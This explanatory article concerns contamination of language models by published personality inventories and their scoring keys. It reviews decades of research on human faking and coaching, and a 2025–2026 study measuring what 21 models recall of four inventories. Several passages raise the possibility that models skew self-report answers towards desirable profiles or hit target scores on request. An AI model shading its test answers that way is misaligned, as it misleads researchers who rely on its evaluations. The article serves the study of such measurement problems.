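# What language models already know about published personality tests, and what that does to their trait scores

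## How personality inventories work and how models come to know them

A personality inventory is a questionnaire made of a fixed set of statements, called items. Respondents rate how well each item describes them, and a psychologist turns the ratings into scores for one or more traits. The trait that an item's author wants it to measure is called its construct. The best-known inventories cover the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists have given such questionnaires to people for about a century. In the last few years, researchers have also given them to large language models to describe the personality that a model displays.

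Language models are trained on enormous collections of text that very probably include the inventories themselves, their scoring instructions and decades of research papers about them. This material may therefore influence a model's trait scores. The size of that influence, and whether anyone can remove it, depend on details of how the tests work.

### From answers to a score

The Big Five Inventory has 44 items. Each completes the phrase "I see myself as someone who ...", and the respondent marks agreement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The University of Wisconsin–Madison's web page *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* lists the item numbers for each trait, including eight for extraversion. PsyToolkit, a free platform for running psychology experiments online, has a shorter form with three items per trait. Its extraversion items are "is talkative", "is outgoing, sociable" and "is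 reserved".

Suppose a respondent answers 4, 5 and 2. Talkative and outgoing people are extraverted, so the 4 and the 5 count as they stand. Agreeing with "is reserved" indicates lower extraversion, so that item is reverse-keyed, and the scorer subtracts the answer from 6, which turns the 2 into a 4. The total is 4 + 5 + 4 = 13, an average of 4.33. Without the reversal, the total would be 11 and the average 3.67, and a very outgoing person would appear only mildly outgoing. On any scale from 1 to *K*, a reverse-keyed answer *a* counts as *K* + 1 − *a*. The scoring key is the set of rules that assign each item to a construct and turn each answer into points.

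Test authors write reverse-keyed items partly because some people agree with whatever is in front of them. *The Items in the 7 Preliminary IPIP Scales Measuring the 7 Factors*, from the International Personality Item Pool, includes a ten-item extraversion scale with five items keyed in each direction. Someone who marks 5 for every item gets 5 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 30, halfway between the lowest possible total (10) and the highest (50), so indiscriminate agreement cancels out. A respondent who knows the key can still get any total they choose.

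### What a score has to rest on

*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of studies in which models take psychological tests, distinguishes reliability from validity. A test is reliable if its results are consistent across occasions, contexts and raters. It is valid to the degree that its scores support the conclusions drawn from them. An employer who uses conscientiousness scores to predict good work needs evidence that high scorers do work better (predictive validity). A researcher who uses the same scores to measure the trait itself needs evidence that the scale fits the theory of that trait (construct validity). Both kinds of evidence come from a particular population. When the respondent is a language model, Ye and colleagues add a worry about construct equivalence, which is whether "extraversion" means the same thing for a model as for a person.

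Personality also differs from ability in how testers measure it. A tester can see ability at work when a pupil solves an unfamiliar equation. Personality and values can usually be measured directly only through introspection, as *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024) notes in discussing tests of GPT models. A person who reads "is talkative" thinks back over dinners and meetings, forms a judgement and picks a number. Personality inventories assume that respondents do something like this.

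Test instructions assume a human respondent. The International Personality Item Pool's *New IPIP 50 item scale* begins by asking respondents to describe themselves as they usually are now, not as they hope to become. It asks them to compare themselves with acquaintances of the same sex and roughly the same age, and promises confidentiality to encourage honesty. It is hard to say what most of this could mean for a language model, which has no such acquaintances. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), a paper on the gap between what models report about themselves and how they behave, includes models' lack of lived experience and possible contamination of the training data among its reasons for caution.

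A model can arrive at its answer to a test item in more than one way. A 4 on "is talkative" might reflect the same tendencies that make the model's ordinary replies long and chatty. It might also reflect an association between that sentence, the Big Five and the way a pleasant, well-adjusted person fills in the form. The score is the same either way, but only the first explanation supports a conclusion about how the model will behave with users.

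Ye and colleagues define a construct in a model as a systematic pattern in its responses, and make no claim about an inner state. This definition doesn't require believing in a self behind the answers, so it avoids the puzzle about introspection. But people care about answers to items like "I am talkative" mainly for what they imply about other situations, and a pattern tied to the wording of a famous questionnaire might not appear outside it.

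### Why the tests are on the open web

Some of this material was deliberately made public. In 1996 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg presented the International Personality Item Pool, then a set of 1,252 items that anyone could use, at a European conference on personality. Its website opened in 1998 with a grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health. The site now holds more than 3,000 items and 250 scales, which visitors may copy, edit or translate for any purpose without permission or payment. Goldberg wrote most of the items and oversaw the site until his death in March 2026.

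The International Personality Item Pool's *Rationale* opens with the complaint that personality assessment had progressed "at a dismally slow pace" since the first inventories. Goldberg attributed this to the fact that the large inventories covering many traits, such as the MMPI, the 16PF and the NEO-PI, were copyrighted commercial products. Other scientists could not use them freely and so could not improve them, and some went decades with little or no revision. Publishers had no incentive to compare their own test with a rival's, so practitioners had no information on which one worked better. Goldberg proposed putting items in the public domain so that researchers everywhere could pool their findings about them.

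The International Personality Item Pool's history page quotes a later account by Revelle and colleagues, who recall, citing Costa and McCrae (1999), that some people expected commercial developers to do a better job of developing tests. Seven specialists were still debating the prospects of public-domain tests at a symposium in 2005. *The International Personality Item Pool and the Future of Public-Domain Personality Measures* (Goldberg, Johnson and colleagues, 2006) summarizes their discussion. By then, psychologists had also built some of the pool's scales to measure the same constructs as commercial inventories. Copyright on an original test therefore does not keep a near equivalent and its scoring key off the web.

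Smaller tests became public without any such campaign, because their authors printed items and scoring keys in books, journal articles and dissertations, which others then copied. The Big Five Inventory is not part of Goldberg's pool, but its items appear in the PhenX Toolkit's *Protocol* page on personality traits and in a university handout, *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research*, with the instructions and the answer scale. UBC Sauder's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* page prints sample items with the trait in brackets after each. Textbooks also print test items, and the sample questionnaire in Noba's *Personality Assessment*, a chapter for students, consists of lightly modified items from Goldberg's pool. Papers that test language models often quote the items too, and post the full prompts online.

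A model takes in such pages during pre-training, the stage at which it learns to predict text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment (a token):

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t};\theta)$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters, which number in the billions. Suppose the training text contains "I see myself as someone who is talkative" followed by "(Extraversion)". Training adjusts $\theta$ so that "Extraversion" becomes a little more probable after those words. One page has little effect, but many pages with the same pairing can make the association strong. A later stage, instruction tuning, turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows requests, and the associations from the first stage remain available to it.

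Researchers use the term "contamination" when a model's training data includes test material or text about it. The term comes from ability testing, where a model that has seen the answers gets an inflated score. Personality items have no correct answers, but a model may learn which trait an item measures, whether agreeing with it raises or lowers the score, how students or job applicants score on average, and which profiles researchers consider healthy. Contamination could raise a trait score, lower it, or leave it unchanged. Developers seldom publish their training data in full, so outsiders usually have to infer exposure from what a model can produce.

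### What a model may know about a test

Saying that a model "knows" a test means only that it can produce the relevant information when prompted. A model can have some parts of this information without the others. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, give the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which showed two separate pieces of knowledge about an item: that it belongs to a ten-item version of the Big Five Inventory, and that it is linked to extraversion. The table lists all the parts for the item "is reserved".

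| What to ask about the model | What it looks like for "is reserved" | Could the item's wording alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have the wording? | It reproduces the item when given the inventory's name and the item's number | No |
| Does it have the name of the instrument? | It attributes the item to the Big Five Inventory | Hardly |
| Does it have the trait? | It answers "extraversion" | Yes |
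| Does it have the scoring key? | It gives 1 point for "agree strongly" and 5 for "disagree strongly" | Often |
| Does it use any of this when it answers? | Its rating would differ if it lacked the knowledge | Does not apply |

Reproducing an item's wording from memory (item recall) is a fairly clear sign of exposure to a test, because nobody could guess that a given item is "is reserved". Naming the trait an item measures (construct recognition) is much weaker evidence. The item "is talkative" is transparent, meaning its wording gives away what it measures, so a model with no exposure to personality tests could match it to the right trait from ordinary English. In the tests by Han and colleagues, the models were far better at naming the trait than at supplying an item's wording. Some of that gap must come from reading comprehension, so a researcher who wants to hide a test from a model has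 to deal with comprehension as well as memory.

The name of the instrument may give a model access to the rest of what it has learned about the test. The name links an item to published results, including average scores and interpretations of high and low ones. A model that recognizes an item as part of the Big Five Inventory can draw on all of that, while one that recognizes only that the item concerns sociability is limited to its general knowledge of sociable people.

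A test's scoring key can't always be worked out from the wording of its items. The Human Values Scale, a questionnaire about what people find important in life, reverses the usual direction, with 1 meaning "very much like me" and 6 meaning "not like me at all", so scorers have to invert every answer to make a high number indicate a strong value. Han and colleagues tested models' knowledge of scoring separately, by asking how many points each answer option earns. They also showed that models can apply what they know on request, by telling them to answer so as to reach a given score.

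None of this shows that a model uses its knowledge of a test without being asked to. A personality psychologist may know the scoring key to the Big Five Inventory by heart and still fill it in honestly. To show that a model uses what it knows, an experimenter has to vary what the model can recognize, or what it stands to gain, and see whether its answers change. Han and colleagues measured knowledge and left the question of whether models manipulate their answers in psychological tests to future research.

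### The warnings of 2022 and 2023

Researchers have had this worry almost since they began testing models. Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (*Who is GPT-3?*, 2022) gave GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, the Human Values Scale and the 60-item HEXACO inventory. HEXACO measures honesty-humility, emotionality and four traits close to the Big Five's extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The researchers kept the original items nearly word for word and presented each one separately. For every item, they collected a hundred answers at each of ten settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is, and one more answer with the randomness switched off.

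GPT-3's average scores on the HEXACO were close to people's. On honesty-humility it scored 3.75 out of 5, against 3.76 for men and 3.98 for women in a community sample. Its conscientiousness score of 3.54 was within the range of the human groups, 3.31 to 3.73. Its emotionality score of 3.05 was closer to the men's averages than to the women's, although two thirds of its answers about gender identified it as female.

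Miotto and colleagues cautioned that GPT-3 had plausibly seen both questionnaires in training, so the patterns might be "artefacts of exposure to the material or even demand characteristics". In experimental psychology, demand characteristics are cues from which participants work out what the experimenter expects. A footnote adds that the model may have learned the expected profile from the scientific literature. The averages cannot show whether any of this happened. The human figures for comparison had been in print since 2009, and a model that repeated typical answers would score near them, as would one with an average character. So would a model that mostly chose moderate ratings, since all six of GPT-3's averages lay between 3.05 and 3.75.

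They also identified the remedy that later researchers would try, using items the model cannot have seen, either from unpublished tests or through rephrasing. They recognized the drawback that nobody has validated new or reworded items, whereas the familiar ones have years of human data behind them.

*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) extended the warning to all psychology experiments that treat models as participants. Its August 2024 revision describes the failure to avoid contamination as a significant shortcoming of many studies. Experimenters copied prompts from existing studies without changing the wording or the order of tasks, so a model could simply continue a familiar text. This makes results hard to interpret. In the paper's example, earlier models fell for many of the reasoning traps that catch people, while the latest ones largely did not. The change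 could reflect better reasoning or leakage of the classic problems into the training data.

Hagendorff and colleagues also doubt self-report in particular, because questionnaire answers shift so much with the phrasing of the prompt. They advise reading a score as a property of one model under one prompt, and they prefer experiments in which different underlying abilities or dispositions would lead to visibly different behaviour. They advise anyone who borrows a test to keep its structure but change the wording, agents, order and actions. That works well for a reasoning problem, because the experimenter can still calculate the right answer after changing the names and numbers. A personality item consists mostly of its wording, so a reworded item may measure something slightly different, and researchers need fresh answers from human respondents to find out.

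## People who fake, are coached or have seen the test

Psychologists had to deal with people who could tell what a personality test was for and had a reason to distort their answers long before anyone gave such a test to a language model. Job applicants want to look reliable, and a defendant or a worker claiming compensation may want to look ill. Written advice on faking dates back at least to 1956, when William Whyte included an appendix called "How to Cheat on Personality Tests" in *The Organization Man*. Psychologists have since spent decades measuring how much people can change their scores and what might prevent it.

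### How far people can move their scores

Faking good means deliberately answering so as to look better than one is, and faking bad means the reverse. In the simplest experiment on faking good, researchers ask one group of volunteers to answer an inventory honestly and another group to make the best impression they can. Sometimes the same volunteers do both. Researchers usually report the result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores are spread:

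$$d = \frac{M_{\text{fake}} - M_{\text{honest}}}{SD}$$

If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that the average faker outscores about 69% of the people who answered honestly.

Viswesvaran and Ones published a meta-analysis of such experiments in 1999. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, give its average effect as 0.50 when one group answered honestly and another faked, and 0.70 when the same people did both. The second figure may be higher because people who have just filled in the form honestly find it easier to see which answers to change.

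People don't need to be taught how to fake a personality test. Rosse, Stecher and colleagues (1998), in *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions*, point out that ordinary trait words already carry a value judgement. Words for conscientiousness include "organized", "thorough" and "hardworking", while words for neuroticism include "moody", "nervous" and "depressed". Some items, such as "I am a productive person", have an obviously right answer for anyone who wants a job. In a 1991 study by Paulhus and Bruce, participants asked to match the profiles of hypothetical jobs did so quite successfully.

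People are worse at faking when it is unclear which answer looks good. *How much can people fake on the dark triad* reviews studies of instructed faking on measures of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Volunteers told to make themselves look good lowered their psychopathy scores, as expected. The results for narcissism and Machiavellianism were inconsistent, and several went in the opposite direction to what the reviewers expected.

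### What real applicants do

Experiments in which people are told to fake show what they can do, but not whether job applicants fake without being told to. For years, some test developers maintained that applicants don't. Rosse and colleagues quote the 1986 manual of one employment test, which called faking among applicants "virtually non-existent". Such claims rested partly on studies of students, for whom the scores had no consequences, and of military personnel who took the inventory after they had been sworn in.

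Researchers usually check for faking by comparing job applicants with people who have nothing to gain, often employees already doing the same job (incumbents). *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) pooled 33 comparisons of applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored higher on conscientiousness (*d* = 0.45) and emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism (0.44), but only slightly higher on openness (0.13) and extraversion (0.11). These gaps are smaller than those Viswesvaran and Ones found when people were told to fake, so applicants seem to hold back somewhat. The order of the traits by gap size changed substantially for certain jobs, such as sales, apparently because applicants raise their scores on the traits they think the employer wants.

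Rosse and colleagues tested 197 job applicants and 73 current employees of a property management firm at a Colorado ski resort. The applicants mostly wanted seasonal work as housekeepers, laundry attendants, maintenance workers and desk clerks, and the employees already held such jobs. The researchers assured the employees that management would not see individual answers. Both groups took parts of the NEO-PI-R, a long commercial Big Five inventory, mixed with the Impression Management scale, which is meant to detect people who deliberately describe themselves too favorably. Applicants averaged 11.4 on that scale and employees 7.5. In the scale's published norms, people told to play up their good points average 12.3 and people told to be honest average 5.8.

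The applicants also looked better on nearly every trait score. The gap averaged 0.54 standard deviations on conscientiousness and 0.73 on agreeableness, and was about one standard deviation on the three neuroticism subscales. Only excitement-seeking, which applicants for a housekeeping job have little reason to claim, showed no significant difference.

These comparisons can't rule out that applicants really do have different personalities from incumbents. Rosse and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the firm had hired from the same labour market for years. Testing the same people twice deals with the problem better. Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer (2025), in *Testing personality in student selection*, compared the scores of candidates for teacher training when admission was at stake and when it was not. Scores on all five traits were higher when admission was at stake, with differences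 ranging from 0.19 on agreeableness and 0.29 on extraversion to 0.94 on emotional stability. In *Do applicants fake*, researchers later asked job applicants to take the same inventory again and answer honestly. Between 30% and 50% had raised their scores when applying, depending on how large a difference counted as real.

Some of the traits employers might most want to check are among the easiest to inflate. Anglim et al. (2017) compared the scores of 1,613 job applicants and 1,613 low-stakes research participants on a 200-item version of the HEXACO, the family of inventories that Miotto and colleagues used to test GPT-3. Applicants scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on honesty-humility.

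*Personality measurement, faking, and employment selection* (Hogan, Barrett and Hogan, 2007), the largest piece of evidence on the other side, followed 5,266 people who were rejected for a job and reapplied for it six months later. The researchers reasoned that rejection gave applicants a strong reason to improve their answers. At most 5.2% improved on any given scale, scores were as likely to fall as to rise, and only three people changed on all five scales by more than measurement error would explain. Hogan and colleagues concluded that faking is not a significant problem in real hiring.

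But these people were applicants on both occasions. If they had polished their answers the first time, they could have done the same the second time, and the scores would still match. The researchers more or less accepted this. Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, quote their summary, "all faking all the time", from which the researchers concluded that faking doesn't matter. Tett and Simonet also cite two later studies in which applicants' scores rose considerably on a retest, and a suggestion by Walmsley and Sackett that the rejected applicants may have concentrated on other parts of the selection process, such as the ability test. According to Hogan Assessments' *How Faking Impacts Personality Assessment Results*, the inventory was the Hogan Personality Inventory, which the company sells.

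The retest does show that answers given under pressure are stable. It can't show that they are candid, because it has no low-stakes condition.

### Does it matter if people fake?

The dispute is now mostly about the consequences of faking, above all for predictive validity, the correlation (*r*) between a trait score and some later measure of job performance. Faking does harm because applicants inflate their scores by different amounts. If they all added the same number of points, the ranking and the correlation would not change.

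Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss argued in a 1996 meta-analysis that the harm is negligible. They looked at social desirability scales, which measure the tendency to give answers that look good by common standards. Statistically removing this tendency from the trait scores did not improve prediction, as it should have if the tendency were making prediction less accurate. Desirability scores were also almost unrelated to job performance (a correlation of 0.01) and counterproductive behaviour at work (−0.03), but modestly related to performance in training (0.19).

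Rosse and colleagues thought that this method could hardly have found an effect. Part of their objection concerns what the scales measure. Some people sincerely hold too rosy a view of themselves, which is close to being a personality trait, while others knowingly shade the truth, and most desirability scales mix the two. The other part is statistical. Write *x* for the trait score, *y* for job performance and *z* for the desirability score. The correlation after removing *z* from *x* is

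$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{xz}^2}}$$

Suppose that conscientiousness correlates 0.20 with performance, that desirability is unrelated to performance, and that conscientiousness and desirability correlate 0.43, the average that Rosse and colleagues found among their applicants. The corrected correlation between conscientiousness and performance is then 0.20 / √(1 − 0.43²), or about 0.22. Even with a strong link between faking and the trait score, the correction adds only 0.02, which is smaller than the noise in most studies.

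A correlation also describes all the applicants, while an employer hires the top scorers. Rosse and colleagues therefore ranked the 162 applicants with complete data by conscientiousness and counted the extreme distorters among those the firm would have hired. Extreme distorters were the 21 applicants (13%) whose Impression Management scores were at least three standard deviations above the incumbents' average. The researchers then subtracted each applicant's Impression Management score from their conscientiousness score and ranked everyone again.

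| Share of applicants hired | Number hired | Extreme distorters hired, original ranking | Extreme distorters hired, corrected ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 10% | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| 20% | 32 | 14 | 8 |
| 50% | 81 | 19 | 17 |

If an employer had hired only the top eight, seven of them would have had extreme distortion scores. The person ranked first after the correction had originally ranked fourteenth.

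This finding depends on the Impression Management scale measuring deception. Even among the incumbents, who had little reason to pretend, the scale correlated −0.54 with impulsiveness and 0.39 with deliberation. Careful, self-controlled people may score high on it by telling the truth. Some of the seven were probably just very conscientious, but it's impossible to tell from the data how many. Retesting avoids this problem. Tett and Simonet report that Griffith and colleagues retested successful applicants six months after hiring and found that some who had scored high on conscientiousness now scored lower. An employer who had used the later scores would have made substantially different choices.

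Two recent meta-analyses with better-matched data both find that personality tests predict outcomes less well when people have a motive to fake. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, compared 80 pairs of honest and motivated samples. Correlations with outcomes were 0.05 to 0.08 lower in the motivated samples, which kept 64% to 72% of the validity found in the honest ones. The drop appeared among real applicants as well as volunteers told to fake. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, found a larger gap in matched studies, where validity was 0.27 when little was at stake and 0.12 when a job was. In their unmatched studies the figures were 0.17 and 0.13. The estimates for real hiring therefore agree closely, but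 it is less certain how well the tests work when people have no reason to fake. Tett, who co-wrote the second paper, has long argued that faking does damage, but Speer and colleagues also found a loss. Faking now appears to reduce validity without eliminating it.

Some psychologists defend faking more radically, arguing that working out what an employer wants and presenting it is a skill the job will also require. One of them, Hollenbeck, asked how anyone who can't fake a personality item could smile all day at Disney. Robert Hogan and his colleagues give this view a theoretical basis. They argue that people always present the identity they would like others to see, at work as much as on a questionnaire, and that there is no reliably known inner self to check the answers against. They consider a score valid if it corresponds to the reputation the person earns.

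Tett and Simonet reply that a test has to measure the trait it is named for. Their example is a conscientiousness scale for hiring wedding planners. If its scores predict success only because they reflect social skill, the employer has learned nothing about conscientiousness, may already be measuring social skill elsewhere, and can't improve the scale because nobody knows what makes it work. They add that the people with the most room to fake upwards are those who honestly see themselves as low on the trait. So the applicants who gain most are the ones the scale was supposed to screen out.

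### Coaching, and tests on the open web

The fakers described so far relied on common sense. Experiments related to clinical and legal testing examine what happens when respondents are given inside information about the test. Most use the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long list of true-or-false statements that psychologists use to assess mental disorders. Its validity scales are groups of items that measure how someone is approaching the test. The L scale consists of small virtues that few people could honestly claim. The F scale consists of complaints that hardly anyone in the general population reports, so a very high score suggests exaggeration. The K scale measures subtler defensiveness.

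In 1993, Rogers, Bagby and Chakraborty tested whether people feign an illness better after learning about the illness or about the validity scales, which detect faking. Volunteers pretended to have schizophrenia on the revised test, the MMPI-2, after receiving a description of the disorder, an account of how the test detects faking, both or neither. Knowing about schizophrenia did little to help them pass for patients, while knowing how the test detects faking helped considerably more, and about a third of the volunteers with that information escaped detection. Wetter, Baer and colleagues got a compatible result the same year. They described post-traumatic stress disorder or paranoid schizophrenia to volunteers and paid them for convincing performances, and the validity scales still separated the fakers from real patients.

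The reason is probably how people fake illness. Someone who has read a list of symptoms tends to claim too many and exaggerate their severity, which the F scale is designed to detect. Real patients have some symptoms and lack most others. Reading about the validity scales teaches fakers to hold back, which reading a symptom list does not.

Such information can reach people through their lawyers. In Wetter and Corrigan's 1995 survey, nearly half of the practising attorneys and about a third of the law students thought that clients should usually or always be told about validity scales before a psychological test. A lawyer may see this as ordinary preparation, but a psychologist who interprets the scores needs to know about it.

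The best-known case of exposure involves the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in ten inkblots. Hermann Rorschach published the plates in 1921. In 2009 James Heilman, an emergency doctor in Canada, put all ten on Wikipedia, in an article that also described common answers to each. Psychologists objected that this would spoil a test that clinicians still used, while defenders replied that the images were out of copyright and had already appeared in print and online. In 2013 Schultz and Brabender tested the concern by asking volunteers to imagine that they were being assessed in a child custody case and should make a good impression. Some volunteers read the Wikipedia article first, and they gave more conventional answers, of the kind that would count in a parent's favour. Unlike the desirable answer to an inventory item, the conventional answer to an inkblot can't be guessed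 from the picture, so exposure gives people information that they couldn't get from common sense.

### Remedies

**Subtle items.** One response to faking is to write items whose purpose is hard to see. Research on hiring gives this some support. Birkeland and colleagues found substantially larger gaps between applicants and non-applicants on inventories that measure the Big Five directly than on those that measure them indirectly. The MMPI has many subtle items because its developers kept whatever statements patients and non-patients answered differently, regardless of content. Some psychologists hoped these items would resist faking, but in 1990 Weed, Ben-Porath and Butcher found that scales made of them failed both to describe personality and to detect fakers. An item's purpose may be hard to see because the item has little to do with the trait.

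Validity scales work well against people who don't know about them and less well against people who do. Using them to adjust individual applicants' scores is more doubtful, because the Impression Management scale seems to measure real self-control as well as pretence. After Rosse and colleagues' correction, four of the top eight were still extreme distorters.

**Forced choice.** On an ordinary inventory, a respondent can agree with every flattering statement. A forced-choice inventory groups statements that raters have judged about equally attractive, such as "I keep my promises", "I make friends easily", "I stay calm in a crisis" and "I enjoy new ideas", and the respondent picks the one that fits best. If all four look equally good, a false answer won't make the respondent look better.

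The format can prevent comparisons between people. Suppose that each group contains one statement for each of four traits and that the respondent ranks them, giving 4 points to the best fit and 1 to the worst. Every group then adds up to 10 points, and an inventory of 20 groups to 200, so a respondent who gains points on one trait must lose them on another. Such scores, called ipsative, show which of a person's traits is strongest but not whether the person is more conscientious than somebody else, which is what an employer needs to know. Quasi-ipsative formats loosen the constraint so that totals can differ between people, and normative formats avoid it by having respondents choose between statements about the same trait.

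Early evidence that forced-choice inventories resist faking was encouraging but uneven. In one experiment that Martínez and Salgado cite, faking raised scores by 0.96 standard deviations on an ordinary inventory and by 0.26 on a forced-choice one, while another found that it affected the two formats about equally. A large meta-analysis by Cao and Drasgow found that faking raised forced-choice conscientiousness scores by only 0.23. Martínez and Salgado identified several faults in the analysis. It counted participants twice when they answered under both honest and faking conditions, and much of its sample came from a single study of more than 120,000 people, in which the supposedly honest group had not been told that their answers were for research only. If both groups were trying to impress, the gap between them would be small whatever the format.

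In their own analysis of 82 samples, Martínez and Salgado conclude that forced choice resists faking and that the effects of faking are smaller among real applicants than in experiments. But on conscientiousness, faking raised quasi-ipsative scores by 0.49 standard deviations and ipsative scores by 1.27. These figures include corrections that the older averages for ordinary inventories lack, so a strict comparison with them isn't possible, but an increase of 1.27 is too large to call resistance. A plausible explanation is that statements that are equally attractive in general are not equally attractive to a particular employer. An applicant who guesses that the firm wants reliable people can choose the reliable statement in every group, and the ipsative format heavily rewards that consistency.

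Publishers of clinical tests sell them only to qualified professionals, and psychologists' ethical codes oblige them to protect test materials. The experiments support keeping the workings of validity scales and the pictures secret, because outsiders can't easily guess the key. Secrecy protects transparent items much less. Rosse and colleagues thought the ski resort applicants were probably unfamiliar with personality inventories, yet the applicants still produced better scores than the incumbents on nearly every trait. Secrecy could not have prevented this, because they only needed to read the questions.

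### What carries over to a model

That last point applies almost directly to models. A model can judge "I am a productive person" from its wording, as it can "is talkative", so removing test material from its training data would leave it in roughly the position of those applicants. The coaching experiments are also relevant, because descriptions of schizophrenia and explanations of the F scale are both on the open web, and a model has probably read far more of both than the few pages a coached volunteer was given. But the volunteers were also told to deceive, and no experiment with people shows that knowledge of a test changes scores when nobody wants them changed.

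Researchers can also apply the design of the best human studies to models, by giving a model the same inventory with different things at stake. Some have done this by telling models that a job or a court case depends on the answers. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, a meta-analysis of 20 studies that tested the same people both as applicants and with little at stake, found a stronger effect when the high-stakes test came first. The design works better with models in this respect, because a model without stored memory starts each session afresh and the order of the tests makes no difference.

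Motive is harder to apply to models. Applicants exaggerate to get a job, but nobody has shown that a model gains anything from a high conscientiousness score, or wants to. Instruction tuning might still produce the same pattern of answers, since it rewards replies that people like, and a model could carry that habit into a questionnaire without any aim related to the test. Tett and Simonet describe a similar behavior in people, which Griffith and colleagues call reactive responding. Applicants choose the answer they expect the organization to want without considering whether it is true, so they aren't lying about themselves. Schmit and Ryan found something similar in applicants' answers to a Big Five inventory in 1993. A large common factor, which they called the "ideal employee", ran across the traits and was absent among students. If a model's scores all lean towards one pleasant character,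 reactive responding may be a better description than faking.

The deeper difficulty is establishing a model's true score. Every *d* in the human research compares a motivated answer with an honest one, which researchers can reasonably get by promising confidentiality or by retesting people after they have the job. With a model, an instruction to answer honestly is one more prompt, and a difference between the answers to two prompts gives no reason to treat either set as the model's real personality. Hogan's definition of validity avoids this problem, as does Ye and colleagues' definition of a construct. Researchers can apply Hogan's definition to a model by comparing its questionnaire scores with its conduct in ordinary conversations.

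## What 21 models recall of four inventories

In 2022 Miotto and colleagues could only suspect that GPT-3 had already seen the questionnaires they gave it. Han and colleagues tried to measure such knowledge by testing 21 models on four inventories. Their paper first appeared in October 2025, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published it in March 2026. They conclude that popular inventories show "strong contamination". The evidence for this is good for a handful of models. For the rest it is weaker than the averages suggest, because a model can do well on most of the tasks by reading the items carefully, even if it has never seen them before.

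### Four inventories and five tasks

Han and colleagues chose four inventories because researchers had often given them to language models. One is the 44-item Big Five Inventory. The Portrait Values Questionnaire has 40 short descriptions of a person's goals, and respondents rate how much that person resembles them. It covers ten values, such as achievement, benevolence, tradition and power, and is closely related to the Human Values Scale that Miotto and colleagues gave to GPT-3. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks which considerations matter in deciding what is right and wrong, and whether the respondent agrees with particular moral judgements. It has 32 items, two of which only check attention, and gives scores for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The Short Dark Triad measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, with 24 items in the version Han and colleagues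 used.

The 21 models were eight from OpenAI (from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5), three Gemini models from Google, two Claude models from Anthropic, two Llama 3.1 models from Meta, and three each from the Chinese families Qwen3 and GLM. Each model did every task three times at a temperature of 0.7. The experiment cost about 50 dollars. The table shows the five tasks for item 6 of the Big Five Inventory, "is reserved".

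| Task | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the item | The inventory's name and the number 6 | "is reserved" |
| Fill in the keyword | The item with its most informative word blanked out | "reserved" |
| Name the trait | The inventory's name, the list of its traits, and the item | Extraversion |
| Score the options | The item, its trait, and the options from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly" | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
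| Hit a target score | The item, its trait, the options, and a target such as 5 points | "Disagree strongly" |

A psychology expert chose the keywords to blank out, and three other people then independently chose their own. Their agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.75 on the Short Dark Triad to 0.92 on the Big Five Inventory, so the choice of keyword depended little on who made it.

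The prompts give the model different amounts of information. Only the rebuilding task leaves out the item, so a model can attempt every other task by reading the item. The keyword prompt doesn't name the inventory. The two scoring prompts name the trait and tell the model to reverse the scoring where the item requires it.

### How the answers become numbers

For the rebuilding task, Han and colleagues wanted to give credit for paraphrases, so they compared meanings instead of checking for identical wording. They used an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers (a vector) in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors, *a* and *b*, line up:

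$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

If the vectors had only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, would have a similarity of 0. Two texts that merely share a topic usually score well above 0, so a low positive score doesn't show that a model remembers anything.

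The keyword task has a simpler measure, the share of items for which the model supplies the right word.

For the trait task, Han and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy. Suppose that a model labels ten items of the Big Five Inventory as extraversion, and that six of them really are among its eight extraversion items. Its precision, the share of its labels that are right, is 6/10. Its recall, the share of the real extraversion items that it found, is 6/8. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

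$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.75}{0.6 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

Han and colleagues average this figure over all the traits in an inventory. A perfect score is 1. Random labelling scores about 1 divided by the number of traits, or 0.2 for the Big Five Inventory and 0.1 for the ten values.

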